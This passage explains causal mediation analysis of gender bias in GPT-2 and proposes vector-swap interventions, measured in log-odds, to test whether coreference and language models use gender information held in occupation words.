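Vig and colleagues test individual components, such as neurons, to find out which parts of the model are responsible. To measure the indirect effect of a component $z$, they keep "nurse" in the prompt but set $z$ to the value it takes when the prompt says "man". To measure the direct effect, they replace "nurse" with "man" in the prompt but hold $z$ at its value for "nurse". A large indirect effect means that changing $z$ alone can alter the model's choice of pronoun.

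They also applied the method to WinoBias sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the model must choose between "was caring" and "was screaming". In a version of GPT-2 with 144 attention heads, setting 10 of them to their values for "he" had as much effect as setting all of them.

Their results for individual words do not answer the question about men and women. In the same model, the average total effect was 129 for stereotypically female occupations and 15 for stereotypically male ones, but the intervention replaced the occupation itself, with "man" in the first case and "woman" in the second. It measured how differently the model treats "nurse" and "man", not how much "he" or "she" affects the vector for "nurse". The averages can also depend on a few extreme words. For example, three effects of 10 and one of 400 average about 108. In the next larger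 GPT-2, the difference was much smaller, at 121 against 95.

### An intervention on the male–female gap

To test whether the ELMo-based coreference system uses the referent gender in an occupation word's vector, a researcher could take the sentence "the developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake" and make a second version with "he" instead of "she". The researcher would then replace the vector for "secretary" in the "she" version with the one from the "he" version, leaving the pronoun's vector alone. If this made the system less likely to link "she" to the secretary, the system would be using that gender information. If nothing changed over many sentences, the gender that a probe finds in the occupation word's vector would be irrelevant to this system's answers.

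Comparing male and female contexts also requires a gender-neutral prompt. In a left-to-right language model, one could take the prompt "After lunch, the engineer said that" and replace the vector for "engineer" with the one from "After her lunch, the engineer said that", then with the one from "After his lunch, the engineer said that". Because the original prompt contains no gendered word, any change in the predicted pronoun must come through the vector for "engineer".

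The researcher should measure this change in log-odds, because the change in probability also depends on the model's masculine default. Suppose the model gives "she" a probability of 20% and "he" 80% for the neutral prompt. If the two replacement vectors shift the log-odds by 2.2 in opposite directions, "she" rises to 69% with the female vector and "he" to 97% with the male one. The matching pronoun is 28 percentage points more likely in the male case, even though the two vectors have equally strong effects. The model would be making weaker use of female information only if the female vector shifted the log-odds by less than the male one. If it shifted them by 1.1 instead of 2.2, for example, "she" would reach only 43%.

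Such a difference would have to hold for both stereotypically male and female occupations and exceed the effect of random changes of the same size. The researcher would also need to repeat the test in several layers, since a vector may matter in one layer but not another.

Comparing individual sentences would connect the result to the probe. If the probe mislabels female contexts because little information from "her" reached the vectors, the mislabeled vectors should also affect the predicted pronoun least. If they shifted the prediction as much as the correctly labeled vectors, the mistakes would be a fault of the probe.
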